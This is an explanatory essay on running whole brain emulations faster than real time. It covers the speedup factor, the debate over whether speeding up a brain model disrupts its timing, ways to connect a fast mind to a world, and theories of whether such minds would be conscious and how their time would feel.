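# Running minds faster than real time: the objections, and whether simulated environments can keep up

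## What it means to run a mind faster

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method, which is to scan a brain's structure in detail and build a model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this for a human being. If somebody did, the model could be moved to a faster computer, where the mind would do a day's thinking in less than a day. Since at least 1994, writers have speculated about minds running many times faster than ours. Critics have replied that such a mind would malfunction, go mad from lack of stimulation, or achieve much less than its speed would lead us to expect.

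### What an emulation is

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console reproduces, step by step, what the console's processor and memory did, so the old games run on it unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causes, at some suitable level of description. They count an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

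*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can learn the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains too little information to determine the structure of the diarist's brain.

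Nearly all the arguments about speed concern emulations, which are computer models of particular brains detailed enough to reproduce their function. Some writers extend the arguments to AI systems that would not be copies of anyone's brain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers how fast such an AI could think.

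Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a brain could be emulated from a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without a theory of how the brain as a whole produces thought. The economist Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding what the software does. An emulation also needs a body. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, included an adequate one, real or virtual, in his definition of the technology.

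All this is a long way off. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues cited models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Researchers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these networks used simplified neurons, served as tests of the hardware, and did not model any particular person. Simulating a mammal's brain even in real time strains today's computers.

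### The speedup factor

An emulation advances in small jumps. At each one the program takes the current state of the model, adds whatever input has arrived, and computes the next state. Sandberg and Bostrom write this as

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

where x is the state (the voltage of every simulated neuron, the strength of every synapse, and whatever else the model includes), I is the input and f is the rule. Each update moves the model forward by one time step, a fixed slice of simulated time. Nothing in f refers to the clock on the wall.

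If the time step is a tenth of a millisecond, ten thousand updates make up one second of the mind's activity. A computer that takes a second to do those updates runs the mind at human speed, and one that takes a tenth of a second runs it ten times faster. If the inputs at each step are the same, every state is the same too. Random noise in the model need not change this, because the program can draw its random numbers step by step.

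The speedup factor, k, is the number of seconds of the mind's own activity that pass per second of outside time:

k = time step ÷ computing time per step

If each time step simulates a tenth of a millisecond and the computer takes a tenth of a microsecond to compute it, k is 1,000. At k = 1 the mind runs at human speed, below 1 it runs slower, and at 0 it is paused.

Chemistry and the length of nerve fibres set the pace of a living brain, and its owner cannot change them. An emulation's pace depends on the machine, the efficiency of the program and the amount of biological detail it tracks, since a more detailed model needs more work per step. None of these is a trait of the person, so the same emulation could run at k = 1 during a conversation and at k = 1,000 afterwards. Hanson later predicted that emulations in a society would run at a wide range of speeds, depending on purpose and incentive.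 AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes some living out whole lifetimes while others start on a single thought.

The table shows the arithmetic for three values of k. "Subjective time" here means time counted by the steps of the mind's own processing, not how long that time would feel.

| Speedup factor k | Outside time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one outside second | Subjective time in an eight-hour working day outside |
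|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 seconds | 3.3 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 333 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | 913 years |

The best-known picture of a sped-up mind is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures hold up if the emulation never rests, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed gives it about four and a half years. Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches fall towards the carpet for several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a cup takes just under half a second to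 fall one metre, or about an hour and a quarter for a mind running 10,000 times faster.

People expect numbers this large mostly because electronic parts are so much faster than biological ones. If Anyone Builds It offers a rough calculation. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons, by its figure, fire about a hundred times a second. If the work of a single neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, thought could still run 10,000 times faster than ours. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what physics permits, and explicitly not as a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would require. The calculation also leaves out the work of determining whether a neuron should fire. The ratio of component speeds is a reason to take large values of k seriously, but it is not a measurement of k for any machine.

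### Faster, cleverer, more numerous

Raising k does not make a mind more intelligent. Bostrom's book distinguishes faster minds from more intelligent ones. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* uses the book's definition of a speed superintelligence, which can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and also qualitatively much more intelligent. A higher k gives an emulated physicist more time to work on a problem before the outside world expects an answer, but it doesn't help with a problem that the physicist could not solve in any amount of time.

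Running many copies at ordinary speed is different again. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Its next example is finding a fact on the internet quickly. One person running at ten times normal speed should find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side will find it only a bit sooner than one would, unless they can divide up the search cleverly. Groups also lose time talking to each other.

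A thousand copies of a mind at k = 1 and one mind at k = 1,000 need about the same number of updates per second. After one outside day, the copies have done a thousand separate days of work, one each, while the fast mind has had 2.7 years to follow a single line of thought. A machine that can run the copies may not be able to run the fast mind, because the copies can run in parallel, but the fast mind must finish each step before starting the next.

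One apparent advantage of groups is that their members know different things and try different approaches. According to the guide, this advantage is probably not unique to groups, since a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. Copies of one person also start out with little variety, so Hanson thought that large families of copies might do worse in trades that reward creativity. He still expected copying to change society more than speed would, because an employer could have a trained worker as quickly as a factory could build the hardware. Discussions of running minds faster mostly don't cover copying.

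### Three ways to connect a fast mind to a world

Two runs at different speeds match step for step only if their inputs match, so it matters a great deal where the inputs come from. There are three arrangements for supplying them to consider, and an objection that is serious for one can be irrelevant to another. People on both sides have sometimes argued about different arrangements without noticing.

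**A fast mind fed by the live physical world** sees through cameras and acts through a robot body or some other machine, while the world runs at its normal speed. At a speedup of k = 1,000, an ordinary camera taking 60 pictures a second delivers a new one about every 17 subjective seconds. Better cameras help only up to a point. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) explains that a sensor taking f samples a second in light of intensity I collects only I/f units of energy per sample. An eye that works a thousand times faster therefore gets a thousandth of the light in each sample. Motors and limbs are also slow to respond when the delay is measured in a fast controller's processing cycles.

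Hanson's remedy was to shrink the body, since small things can move quickly. Hanson estimated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold its own brain and move about 260 times faster than ours, assuming computers built from molecular-scale mechanical parts. It would draw about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air. Hanson also suggested keeping the brain in one place and having it steer distant bodies over fast connections.

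**A fast mind in an equally fast simulated world, with no outside contact.** In joint speedup, the computer runs the mind, a simulated body and simulated surroundings faster by the same factor, k. We can treat all three as a single large state x with no outside input, so the argument about matching runs applies to everything in it. Simulated rain falls at its usual rate relative to the mind watching it. Every clock the inhabitant could consult also runs k times faster, so the inhabitant can't measure k from inside. As Sandberg puts it, "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change". The remaining question is whether a computer can produce the surroundings k times faster, and what that would require.

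**The mind can live in the same fast simulated world but exchange stored text, recordings and other data with the outside.** An hour-long recording plays for an hour of subjective time, which at k = 1,000 takes 3.6 seconds outside. Even at k = 1,000,000, a connection that carries a billion bits per second delivers a thousand bits per subjective second, enough to supply plain text faster than most people read. Conversation, however, involves long delays. If a colleague outside takes an hour to answer an email, the fast mind waits ten subjective hours at k = 10, about six weeks at k = 1,000 and 114 years at k = 1,000,000.

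### Where the dispute began

"Fast Minds and Slow Computers", which Jacob Cannell posted in 2011 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, imagines a human-like mind running on an artificial cortex a million times faster than a brain. Other computers would not have sped up with it, so an ordinary workstation would seem extremely slow to the mind, and graphics chips could not draw a virtual world fast enough for it to live in. Cannell placed the mind in a dark room with a text terminal, where it could still write a book about every thirty seconds. Readers disagreed about whether this amounted to solitary confinement, whether other fast minds would be enough company, and how much anyone could accomplish there.

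The second piece was a scornful blog post about brain uploading, written in July 2012 by the biologist PZ Myers, who had done electron microscopy on zebrafish brains. Myers wrote it after another blogger recommended Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Most of the post concerned the difficulty of preserving and scanning a brain, but Myers also asked how anybody could speed up the computations without disrupting the interactions between the brain's parts. Commenters answered that the surroundings could speed up along with the brain. Myers replied that without a sped-up model of the whole universe, the result would be a fast brain in a sensory deprivation tank.

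The two exchanges raised questions that are still in dispute. Does running a brain model faster disrupt its timing? How much of a world does a mind need to stay sane, and can a computer supply that much at the mind's pace? What happens to a mind that waits what feels like weeks or years for each reply? Does extra thinking time produce results if laboratories and other people stay slow? If a fast mind can suffer, it could suffer for centuries during one afternoon outside, so what would the people running the computer owe it?

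## Whether speeding up a brain model disrupts its timing

Myers's most basic complaint was about timing within the brain itself. If running a brain model faster throws its parts out of step with each other, the model will fail in any surroundings. Myers gave several examples of how the brain depends on timing. Some cells respond to phase differences, or how far one rhythmic input lags behind another. Synapses tire with repeated use, and they strengthen or weaken depending on when the cells on either side of them fire. Some responses show hysteresis, meaning they depend on the cell's recent activity as well as its present input. Myers accused people who talk about faster minds of imagining that they can turn all this up with a dial.

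Set out as an argument, the complaint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain works only if its timing is right.
2. Running a model of the brain faster changes its timing.
3. So a model that runs faster will stop working.

There is good evidence that brains depend on timing. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Koene, a neuroscientist who favours emulation, explains that differences in spike times are the basis for strengthening synapses, and so for storing long-term memories. Trains of spikes also carry what we see and hear, and patterns of spikes drive our muscles. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which the order of two spikes determined whether a synapse grew stronger or weaker, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. In 2008 they considered the evidence that exact spike timing is essential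 incomplete, but thought an emulation should track time more finely than about a millisecond to be safe.

The objection uses "timing" in a different sense in each premise. A brain needs the intervals between its events to stay in the right proportions. Running the model faster shortens those intervals as measured by a clock outside the computer, but if they all shrink by the same factor, their proportions don't change.

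### The sentence Myers attacked

Myers was responding to a short passage about axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. According to the passage, axons carry spikes at 75 metres per second or less, a limit fixed by our physiology, whereas software minds could move to faster hardware. The passage comes from "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as the blog post *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013) points out. In Myers's post it looks like part of a different paper, the proposal to slice and scan a brain. Muehlhauser had linked to a preprint in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* on 31 March 2012, three and a half months before Myers wrote.

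Salamon (2011) had made the same point in an earlier abstract, as one of four reasons why AI design might advance rapidly after the first human-level AI. Given that origin, the passage is making a claim about digital minds in general, not proposing to speed up the axons in a brain model.

Speeding up only the axons would ruin the model's timing. At 75 metres per second, a spike takes one millisecond to travel 7.5 centimetres. If a programmer made the simulated axons a thousand times faster but left the synapses and cell bodies unchanged, the spike would arrive almost at once, and any cell that compares arrival times would produce the wrong output. Myers's objection holds for this kind of partial speedup, but a faster computer speeds up every part of the model.

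### The same steps, sooner

Several readers made this reply under Myers's post. One of them, Andrew G., wrote that the interactions between the brain's parts are themselves part of the simulation, so they speed up with everything else. He added that it is harder to hold a simulation to real time than to let it run as fast as the processor allows. A real-time simulation has to finish even its most demanding steps by a deadline, while a free-running one can take longer on those steps, which briefly lowers k but changes nothing inside the simulation.

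Paul Christiano, who later became known for research on AI alignment, argued that running a simulation faster always preserves its function. He thought people discuss the timescales of brain processes because these determine how much computation the simulation needs. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a time step of about that length, or one ten to a thousand times shorter if the model must track individual channels and enzymes.

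In Sandberg and Bostrom's update rule, with the input written out step by step, the state s(t) and the input i(t) determine the next state through a rule F:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t))

Two machines that start from the same s(0) and receive the same inputs must therefore compute the same s(1), then the same s(2), and so on, whatever their speeds. If each time step covers h seconds, a machine running at speedup k reaches state t after t × h ÷ k seconds of outside time. (Whether the same sequence of states would also give the same experience is a separate question.)

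The proof needs two conditions. F must not consult any clock outside the simulation, and the inputs must match step for step.

Myers replied that no simple speed slider can exist, because the brain is non-linear and its parameters don't all scale in the same way. But the proof doesn't assume that F is linear, and the parameters don't need to be scaled, since a faster machine uses the same ones. Myers had mentioned, for example, that different axons have different length constants. A length constant is the distance over which a voltage fades as it spreads along a fibre, typically 2 to 5 millimetres. It is a number in F, and computing F faster doesn't change it.

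The model can compute its next state from its present state alone and still reproduce fatigue and hysteresis, which depend on the past, because the present state includes a record of the relevant past. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that short-term changes such as fatigue usually need one to three extra variables per synapse. Suppose a tired synapse recovers one two-thousandth of its remaining deficit at each step of 0.1 milliseconds. After 2,000 steps, or 200 simulated milliseconds, it will have recovered about 63% of the loss. At k = 1,000, those steps take 200 microseconds of real time, but there are still 2,000 of them in which the synapse can recover and the cells around it can tire it again.

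Delays are also counted in steps. A spike that needs one millisecond to travel down an axon waits in a queue for ten steps. The delay at the synapse, where chemicals diffuse from one cell to the next, is a number of steps too. One reader objected that this delay limits the brain more than the speed of its axons does. That may well be right, but it doesn't change how the model handles the delay.

Speeding up the model also preserves phase differences. If two inputs each repeat every 25 milliseconds and one lags the other by 5 milliseconds, the lag is a fifth of a cycle. At k = 1,000, the cycle takes 25 microseconds of outside time and the lag takes 5 microseconds, which is still a fifth of a cycle.

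This argument assumes that F is a good model of the brain, which nobody can yet provide. A model that leaves out fatigue or gets the plasticity rule wrong will behave incorrectly at any speed, including k = 1, so much of Myers's list is best read as a list of what an emulation must contain. Dividing time into steps also introduces some error, because real neurons can fire between steps. The size of that error depends on the length of the time step, not on how long the computer takes to process it.

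### Two spikes, five milliseconds apart

Plasticity is the hardest item on the list, because a mistake there would alter what the mind remembers. Consider a simplified rule. When the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, the synapse between them strengthens by

1% × e^(−Δt ÷ 20 ms)

where Δt is the interval between the two spikes. The closer together the spikes, the greater the change. If the receiving cell fires first, the synapse weakens instead.

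Suppose the time step is 0.1 milliseconds, the sending cell fires at step 1,000 and the receiving cell fires at step 1,050. The program counts 50 steps, multiplies by 0.1 and gets an interval of 5 milliseconds. The table compares a correct program at two speeds with a faulty one that measures the interval using the computer's clock.

| | k = 1 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000, faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
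| Steps between the spikes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Outside time between the spikes | 5 ms | 0.005 ms | 0.005 ms |
| Interval used in the rule | 5 ms | 5 ms | 0.005 ms |
| Change in the synapse | +0.78% | +0.78% | +1.00% |

The correct program produces the same memory at both speeds. The faulty one strengthens the synapse too much, and the error is far larger for other pairs of spikes. Spikes 100 milliseconds apart should change the synapse by less than 0.01%. The faulty program would treat them as a tenth of a millisecond apart and strengthen the synapse by almost the full 1%. A mind running on it would form strong associations between events that had little to do with each other. This is much like the breakdown that Myers predicted, but the cause is a programming error that breaks the first condition of the proof.

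An engineer could also raise k, the time step divided by the computing time per step, by making each step longer, but this damages the model's timing. With steps of 10 milliseconds, both spikes in the example could fall within a single step. The program would then have no record of which came first, so it could not determine whether the synapse should strengthen or weaken. Any claim about a fast simulation should include the length of its time step, since the proof does not cover speed gained by dropping detail.

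Speeding up a brain model can also change its rounding errors. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and a faster machine that divides the work among more processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digit. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until two runs no longer match. So a faster machine might not reproduce exactly the same thoughts. They argue that this needn't matter, because living brains are noisy and produce meaningful states anyway. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the original brain could have done. Programmers who want an exact match can also fix the order of the sums, though this may slow the model down.

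### A simulated engine and a faster computer

Marcus Ranum, another reader of the post, described an almost perfect simulation of a V-8 car engine, including the heat, valves, bearings and oil, that is sped up to 10,000 revolutions per minute. A real engine would eventually blow up at that speed because the oil could no longer protect the bearings, so an accurate simulation should too. If the programmers prevent this, Ranum argued, they are no longer simulating an engine.

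Andrew G. answered that running a simulation of an engine at 1,000 revolutions per minute ten times faster is different from simulating an engine at 10,000. Suppose the oil needs 30 milliseconds to flow back over a bearing. At 1,000 revolutions per minute each turn takes 60 milliseconds, so the oil returns within half a turn. At k = 10, an outside observer sees 10,000 turns in a minute, but the oil also flows ten times faster and still returns within half a turn. To simulate an engine at 10,000 revolutions per minute, we would have to open the simulated throttle. Each turn would then take 6 simulated milliseconds and the bearing would go round five times before the oil returned, so the engine would fail at every value of k, including k = 1.

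In terms of the equation, the throttle is part of the input and the engine's speed is part of the state, but the speedup factor is neither. Revving the engine would correspond to making every simulated neuron fire ten times as often per simulated second, which could well exhaust its synapses. Running an emulation at k = 10 leaves that rate unchanged. Another reader compared it to playing a film at double speed, which doesn't change how long the story takes for its characters. Ranum accepted the point and apologised for the confusion.

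Ranum's other example came from helping to move the core of a Unix operating system onto a faster version of its hardware in the early 1980s. Such software can contain hidden assumptions about timing, for example that a disk drive will be ready after a certain number of processor ticks. On the new machine the right number might be a hundred times larger or smaller, and the system could miss a signal and fail to wake its network controller. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

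Suppose the drive takes 10 milliseconds to respond and the old processor ticks once every microsecond, so the drive is ready after 10,000 ticks. If the new processor ticks a hundred times faster and the drive is no quicker, the drive needs a million ticks, and a program that waits for only 10,000 will try to use the drive before it is ready. The drive was in effect an outside clock that the software depended on, though nobody had intended this.

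A simulation of the whole old computer, including its drive, could run a hundred times faster without the fault appearing, because the drive would still be ready after 10,000 simulated ticks. But *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* goes too far when it claims that a change of speed affects software only if programmers write code to react to it. Ranum's operating system is a counterexample. An emulation would be a very large piece of software, and its builders would have to look for timing dependencies like this one.

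### Where the objection still holds

Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation as connected programs that separately simulate the brain, the body and the environment. These programs can get out of sync if they run on separate processors and don't wait for each other. The usual remedy is to start each step only after every program has finished the previous one and shared its results. This keeps the timing right, but the whole system runs only as fast as its slowest part.

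The distance between computers has a similar effect. A signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross the brain along its fastest axons. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom give 300 kilometres as the maximum distance between computers sharing an emulation at human speed. At k = 1,000 the limit would be 300 metres. If the computers are further apart, a message may arrive after it is due in simulated time. The receiving computer can wait for it, which lowers k, or carry on without it, which disrupts the model's timing.

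In asynchronous hardware, each unit acts when a message reaches it rather than in step with the others. If engineers install faster processors but keep the same wiring, two messages may arrive in a different order, and the simulated neurons could respond to the wrong spike first. Stamping every message with its simulated time solves the problem, provided that each unit waits to process it until no earlier message can still arrive.

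Analog circuits come closest to what Myers had in mind. In the standard mathematical model of a neuron, the cell membrane behaves like a capacitor and its ion channels like variable resistors. A digital computer stores their values as numbers, but on an analog chip engineers can build the neuron out of actual capacitors and resistors, and physics then determines how fast the voltages change. A resistance of 10 million ohms and a capacitance of one nanofarad give a time constant of 10 milliseconds, which no clock setting can shorten. To make such a chip a thousand times faster, engineers have to reduce the time constant of every circuit by a factor of a thousand, and any circuit they miss will lag behind the rest. Designers can build in the higher speed from the start, as they do in accelerated neuromorphic chips, but for analog circuits Myers was right that things don't automatically scale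 together.

Slow processes are easy to overlook. Gene activity in neurons, which drives the daily rhythm of sleep and waking, changes over minutes or hours, so a programmer might reasonably update it less often than the voltages. This is harmless if the program measures the interval between updates in simulated time. But if the daily rhythm followed the computer's own clock, one cycle at k = 1,000 would last 2.7 subjective years.

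An emulation could control a biological body through an interface with its nerves, but those nerves would not speed up with the mind. A signal travelling one metre at 75 metres per second takes about 13 milliseconds, which is 13 subjective seconds at k = 1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that early emulations might instead run slower than real brains if computing power was scarce, and that this would limit how well they could interact with the physical world in real time.

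The note that orchestras tune to vibrates 440 times a second. If it were fed live to a mind at k = 1,000, it would arrive at less than one vibration every two subjective seconds, far too low to hear. We also locate sounds partly by comparing when they reach each ear, a difference of at most about 0.6 milliseconds. For the fast mind, the difference would be up to about 0.6 subjective seconds, too long for the cells that make the comparison to use. The rule F would still be working correctly, but the inputs would no longer match those of a mind at human speed, which breaks the second condition of the proof.

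Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, suspected that Myers had been assuming live input. In the same thread he proposed joint speedup, which makes the inputs match again. Myers's later comments suggest that Shulman was at least partly right. Myers granted that a simulation can run at any timescale, but objected that changing the timescale would spoil any input from outside, and that a brain cut off from all input and output would go insane. By then the dispute had moved from the timing of the brain's parts to the fast mind's environment.

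## Whether a fast mind would be conscious, and how long its life would feel

A sped-up brain model that goes through the same states as before will make the same choices, form the same memories and report the same headaches. But the same sequence of states doesn't guarantee that the model feels any pain. If it does, an hour-long headache at k = 1,000 would be over in 3.6 seconds of outside time, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be an hour of pain, 3.6 seconds of pain, or something we have no good way to measure.

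### Whether experience survives a change of speed

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the best-known case for conscious emulations. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defends a principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same conscious experiences, whatever they are made of. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache.) To specify a functional organization, we list a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on the input. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that describing every neuron would probably be enough for a brain.

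Seconds don't appear in this definition or in an emulation's update rule, so an emulation has the same functional organization at k = 1,000 as at k = 1. If the principle is true, it seems to follow that the emulation has the same experiences at both speeds.

That inference has a small gap. Chalmers also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question, since otherwise a sleeping man would share the experiences of his waking twin. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, words this as "corresponding states at corresponding times". But one second after both runs start, the slow run is one second into its day and the fast run is nearly 17 minutes in. They correspond only if we match them step by step. Matching them this way is surely the natural reading of a principle about patterns of cause and effect, but it goes beyond Chalmers's argument,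 which concerns the material of a mind and not its speed.

Chalmers argues that a silicon copy of his brain would be conscious. If it felt nothing, his experience would have to disappear at some point as surgeons replaced his neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. It might vanish all at once when one particular neuron was replaced, but no other known law of nature has a jump like that. If it faded instead, a patient who began with a throbbing headache would feel only a faint twinge halfway through. He would still describe the headache as throbbing, and believe it was, because the chips leave his judgements unchanged. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational and otherwise healthy mind could be so wrong about its own experience, though he offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

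We can adapt the argument to speed by taking a whole emulation in joint speedup and raising k by 1% at a time, which would bring it from 1 to just over 1,000 in 695 steps. We would have to speed up all the neurons together, since neurons running at different speeds would fall out of sync. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish at a single 1% increase or fade while the mind went on sincerely reporting its headache. Both seem about as implausible as they did for silicon. We could change k in the middle of a headache, and the mind would have no way to notice.

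None of this will persuade somebody who doubts that the emulation was conscious at k = 1. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, shows how such a doubter could answer Chalmers. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across living neural tissue, much as water is H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace the neurons of a patient with a vivid headache, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there would be no fact of the matter about whether he still had the headache. It would not have faded to a faint twinge that he mistook for a vivid pain, and there would be no exact point at which it stopped.

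This reply depends on two assumptions, that consciousness has blurred boundaries and that it consists of patterns spanning much of the brain. Mogensen calls both plausible but controversial. If they hold, they count against the silicon copy being conscious at any speed. To use the reply against fast minds in particular, someone would also have to give a reason to think that a conscious pattern must run at a certain pace.

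### Theories on which the physical machine matters

A few theories of consciousness might supply such a reason, although most concern the machine and not its speed. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, assesses emulation against three leading theories. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about that state. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories describe what a state does, so both allow an emulation to be conscious, and neither requires a particular speed. For example, information about a headache has to reach the speech system before the mind can mention it, but this could take 300 milliseconds or 0.3 milliseconds.

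The third is the biological theory, whose best-known defender is Ned Block. It holds that consciousness depends on our particular neural machinery, perhaps on the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. Software lacks this machinery at any speed, including k = 1. Mandelbaum claims only that this theory is one of the few serious ones we have, not that it is true.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, also ties consciousness to the physical machine instead of the program. Roughly, it identifies consciousness with how much a system's parts, taken together, constrain each other's past and future states beyond what they do separately, which is measured by Φ (phi). In a conventional computer, each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so defenders of the theory expect Φ to be tiny even if the computer perfectly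 simulates a brain. This is an objection to the claim that emulations on ordinary computers would be conscious, whatever their speed. Under the theory, hardware whose physical parts interact as neurons do could still be conscious.

To calculate Φ, we have to decide how long a slice of time counts as one state, and the theory uses whichever length gives the highest Φ. Suppose that length is 100 milliseconds for a human brain. If engineers built a brain-like chip in which every physical interaction ran a thousand times faster, that length would shrink to 0.1 milliseconds. Each state would still constrain the next just as much, so the speedup alone would not change Φ.

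In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked consciousness to the brain's rhythms, suggesting that neurons firing in step, roughly 40 times a second, bind what we see into a single conscious scene. At k = 1,000, an emulation's neurons would fire in step 40,000 times per outside second, but still 40 times per simulated second. If the rhythm matters because of its effect on other neurons, such as making related signals arrive together, the higher speed is harmless. If consciousness instead needed 40 cycles a second by an outside clock, that would strictly limit speed. With a permitted band of 30 to 80 cycles, for example, k could only range from 0.75 to 2. It is hard to see why a brain's experience should depend on an outside clock, but recordings from living brains can't easily rule it out, because nobody can speed up a whole brain a thousandfold and ask the person what they experience.

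Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist, locates consciousness in the electromagnetic field that firing neurons produce. A program can calculate the strength of that field at every point without producing it, because the field a computer produces depends on its own circuits. So McFadden's theory, too, is an objection to digital minds at any speed. It would be relevant to speed only if somebody built a machine that physically reproduced the field at higher frequencies.

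Some philosophers hold that experience mirrors the events it presents, so that hearing a melody involves hearing each note in turn. This view comes closer to an objection to speed. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, notes that the mirroring can be more or less strict. In a strict version, an experience of a one-second tone must itself last one second. At k = 1,000 the emulation's experience lasts a millisecond, so it would be an experience of a one-millisecond tone. The mind would be conscious, but it would report that the tone had lasted a second, which would match its simulated clock.

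Lee rejects mirroring because brains seem to collect signals over a period, compare them, and produce a single representation of the whole period. If our experience comes from that final representation, hearing a one-second tone needn't take a second. The strict version of mirroring also implies that the fast mind is wrong about every duration it has ever perceived, which is much like the systematic error that Chalmers found implausible.

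Timing can matter to a theory of the mind without being an objection to running a mind faster. Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* treats having a mind as a matter of causal organization, which a computation can specify. Miłkowski (2011) objected that computations happen in the physical world, and that their timing is crucial in research on cognition. Psychologists do use timing as evidence. For instance, if people take longer to find a word in a longer list, they are probably checking the words one by one. But this inference depends on how the times compare with each other, and a uniform speedup preserves that.

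The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that speed is essential to intelligence, which is a different claim from saying it is essential to consciousness. He was answering John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man follows a program by hand and so produces Chinese replies that he doesn't understand. Dennett's reason was that a creature that can't work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act isn't intelligent in any practical sense. This is a problem for slow minds. If we react to a falling branch in a quarter of a second, an emulation at k = 1/1,000 would take more than four minutes. At k = 1,000 it would have time to spare, and in joint speedup it would keep pace with its surroundings as we do.

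So nearly all of these theories either allow a fast emulation to be conscious or also rule out a slow one. There are two exceptions. A rhythm theory that relies on an outside clock would rule out consciousness at high k, and strict mirroring would change only what the mind experiences.

### How long a subjective year would feel

A subjective year at k = 1,000 takes 8.8 hours by the outside clock. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, it takes about 316 billion steps, the same number as at k = 1. Felt duration is how long the year seems to the one living through it, and it needn't match the clock time or the number of steps. Even an ordinary minute can feel much longer or shorter than a minute.

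Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, also distinguishes felt duration from judged duration, which is how much time a person believes has passed. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes may believe it was five, but the mistake doesn't make them any better off. The distinction also showed up in experiments with sounds lasting up to half a minute, where people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted.

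Judged duration is easy to predict. An emulation in joint speedup would judge that a year had passed because it would remember a year of simulated days. Its internal sense of time would match. Arstila (2017) describes a standard model in which a pacemaker in the brain gives off pulses, an accumulator counts them, and we estimate a duration from the total. An emulated pacemaker gives off the same number of pulses per simulated minute at any k, so the mind still estimates a minute.

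Felt duration is harder, partly because we can't find out by asking the emulation, which would give the same answer at every speed. It wouldn't complain that time was dragging or flying, since such complaints usually mean that time feels different from normal, and for this mind nothing has changed. Mogensen suggests finding out what varies inside a person when time feels unusually slow or fast, and then asking whether its normal level differs between kinds of minds. He considers two candidates.

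One is the speed of thought. People in car accidents and other emergencies often report that time slowed down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Arstila and another philosopher, Ian Phillips, attribute this to a burst of mental activity. In their view, we sense how long outside events take by comparing them with our own thinking, so when thought speeds up, everything else seems slow.

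On this theory, how long a fast mind's life feels depends on how we connect the mind to a world. With live input at k = 1,000, the world would seem almost frozen, at least until the mind got used to it. In joint speedup, the surroundings speed up as much as the thoughts do, so their relative speed is unchanged and a year in that world still feels like a year.

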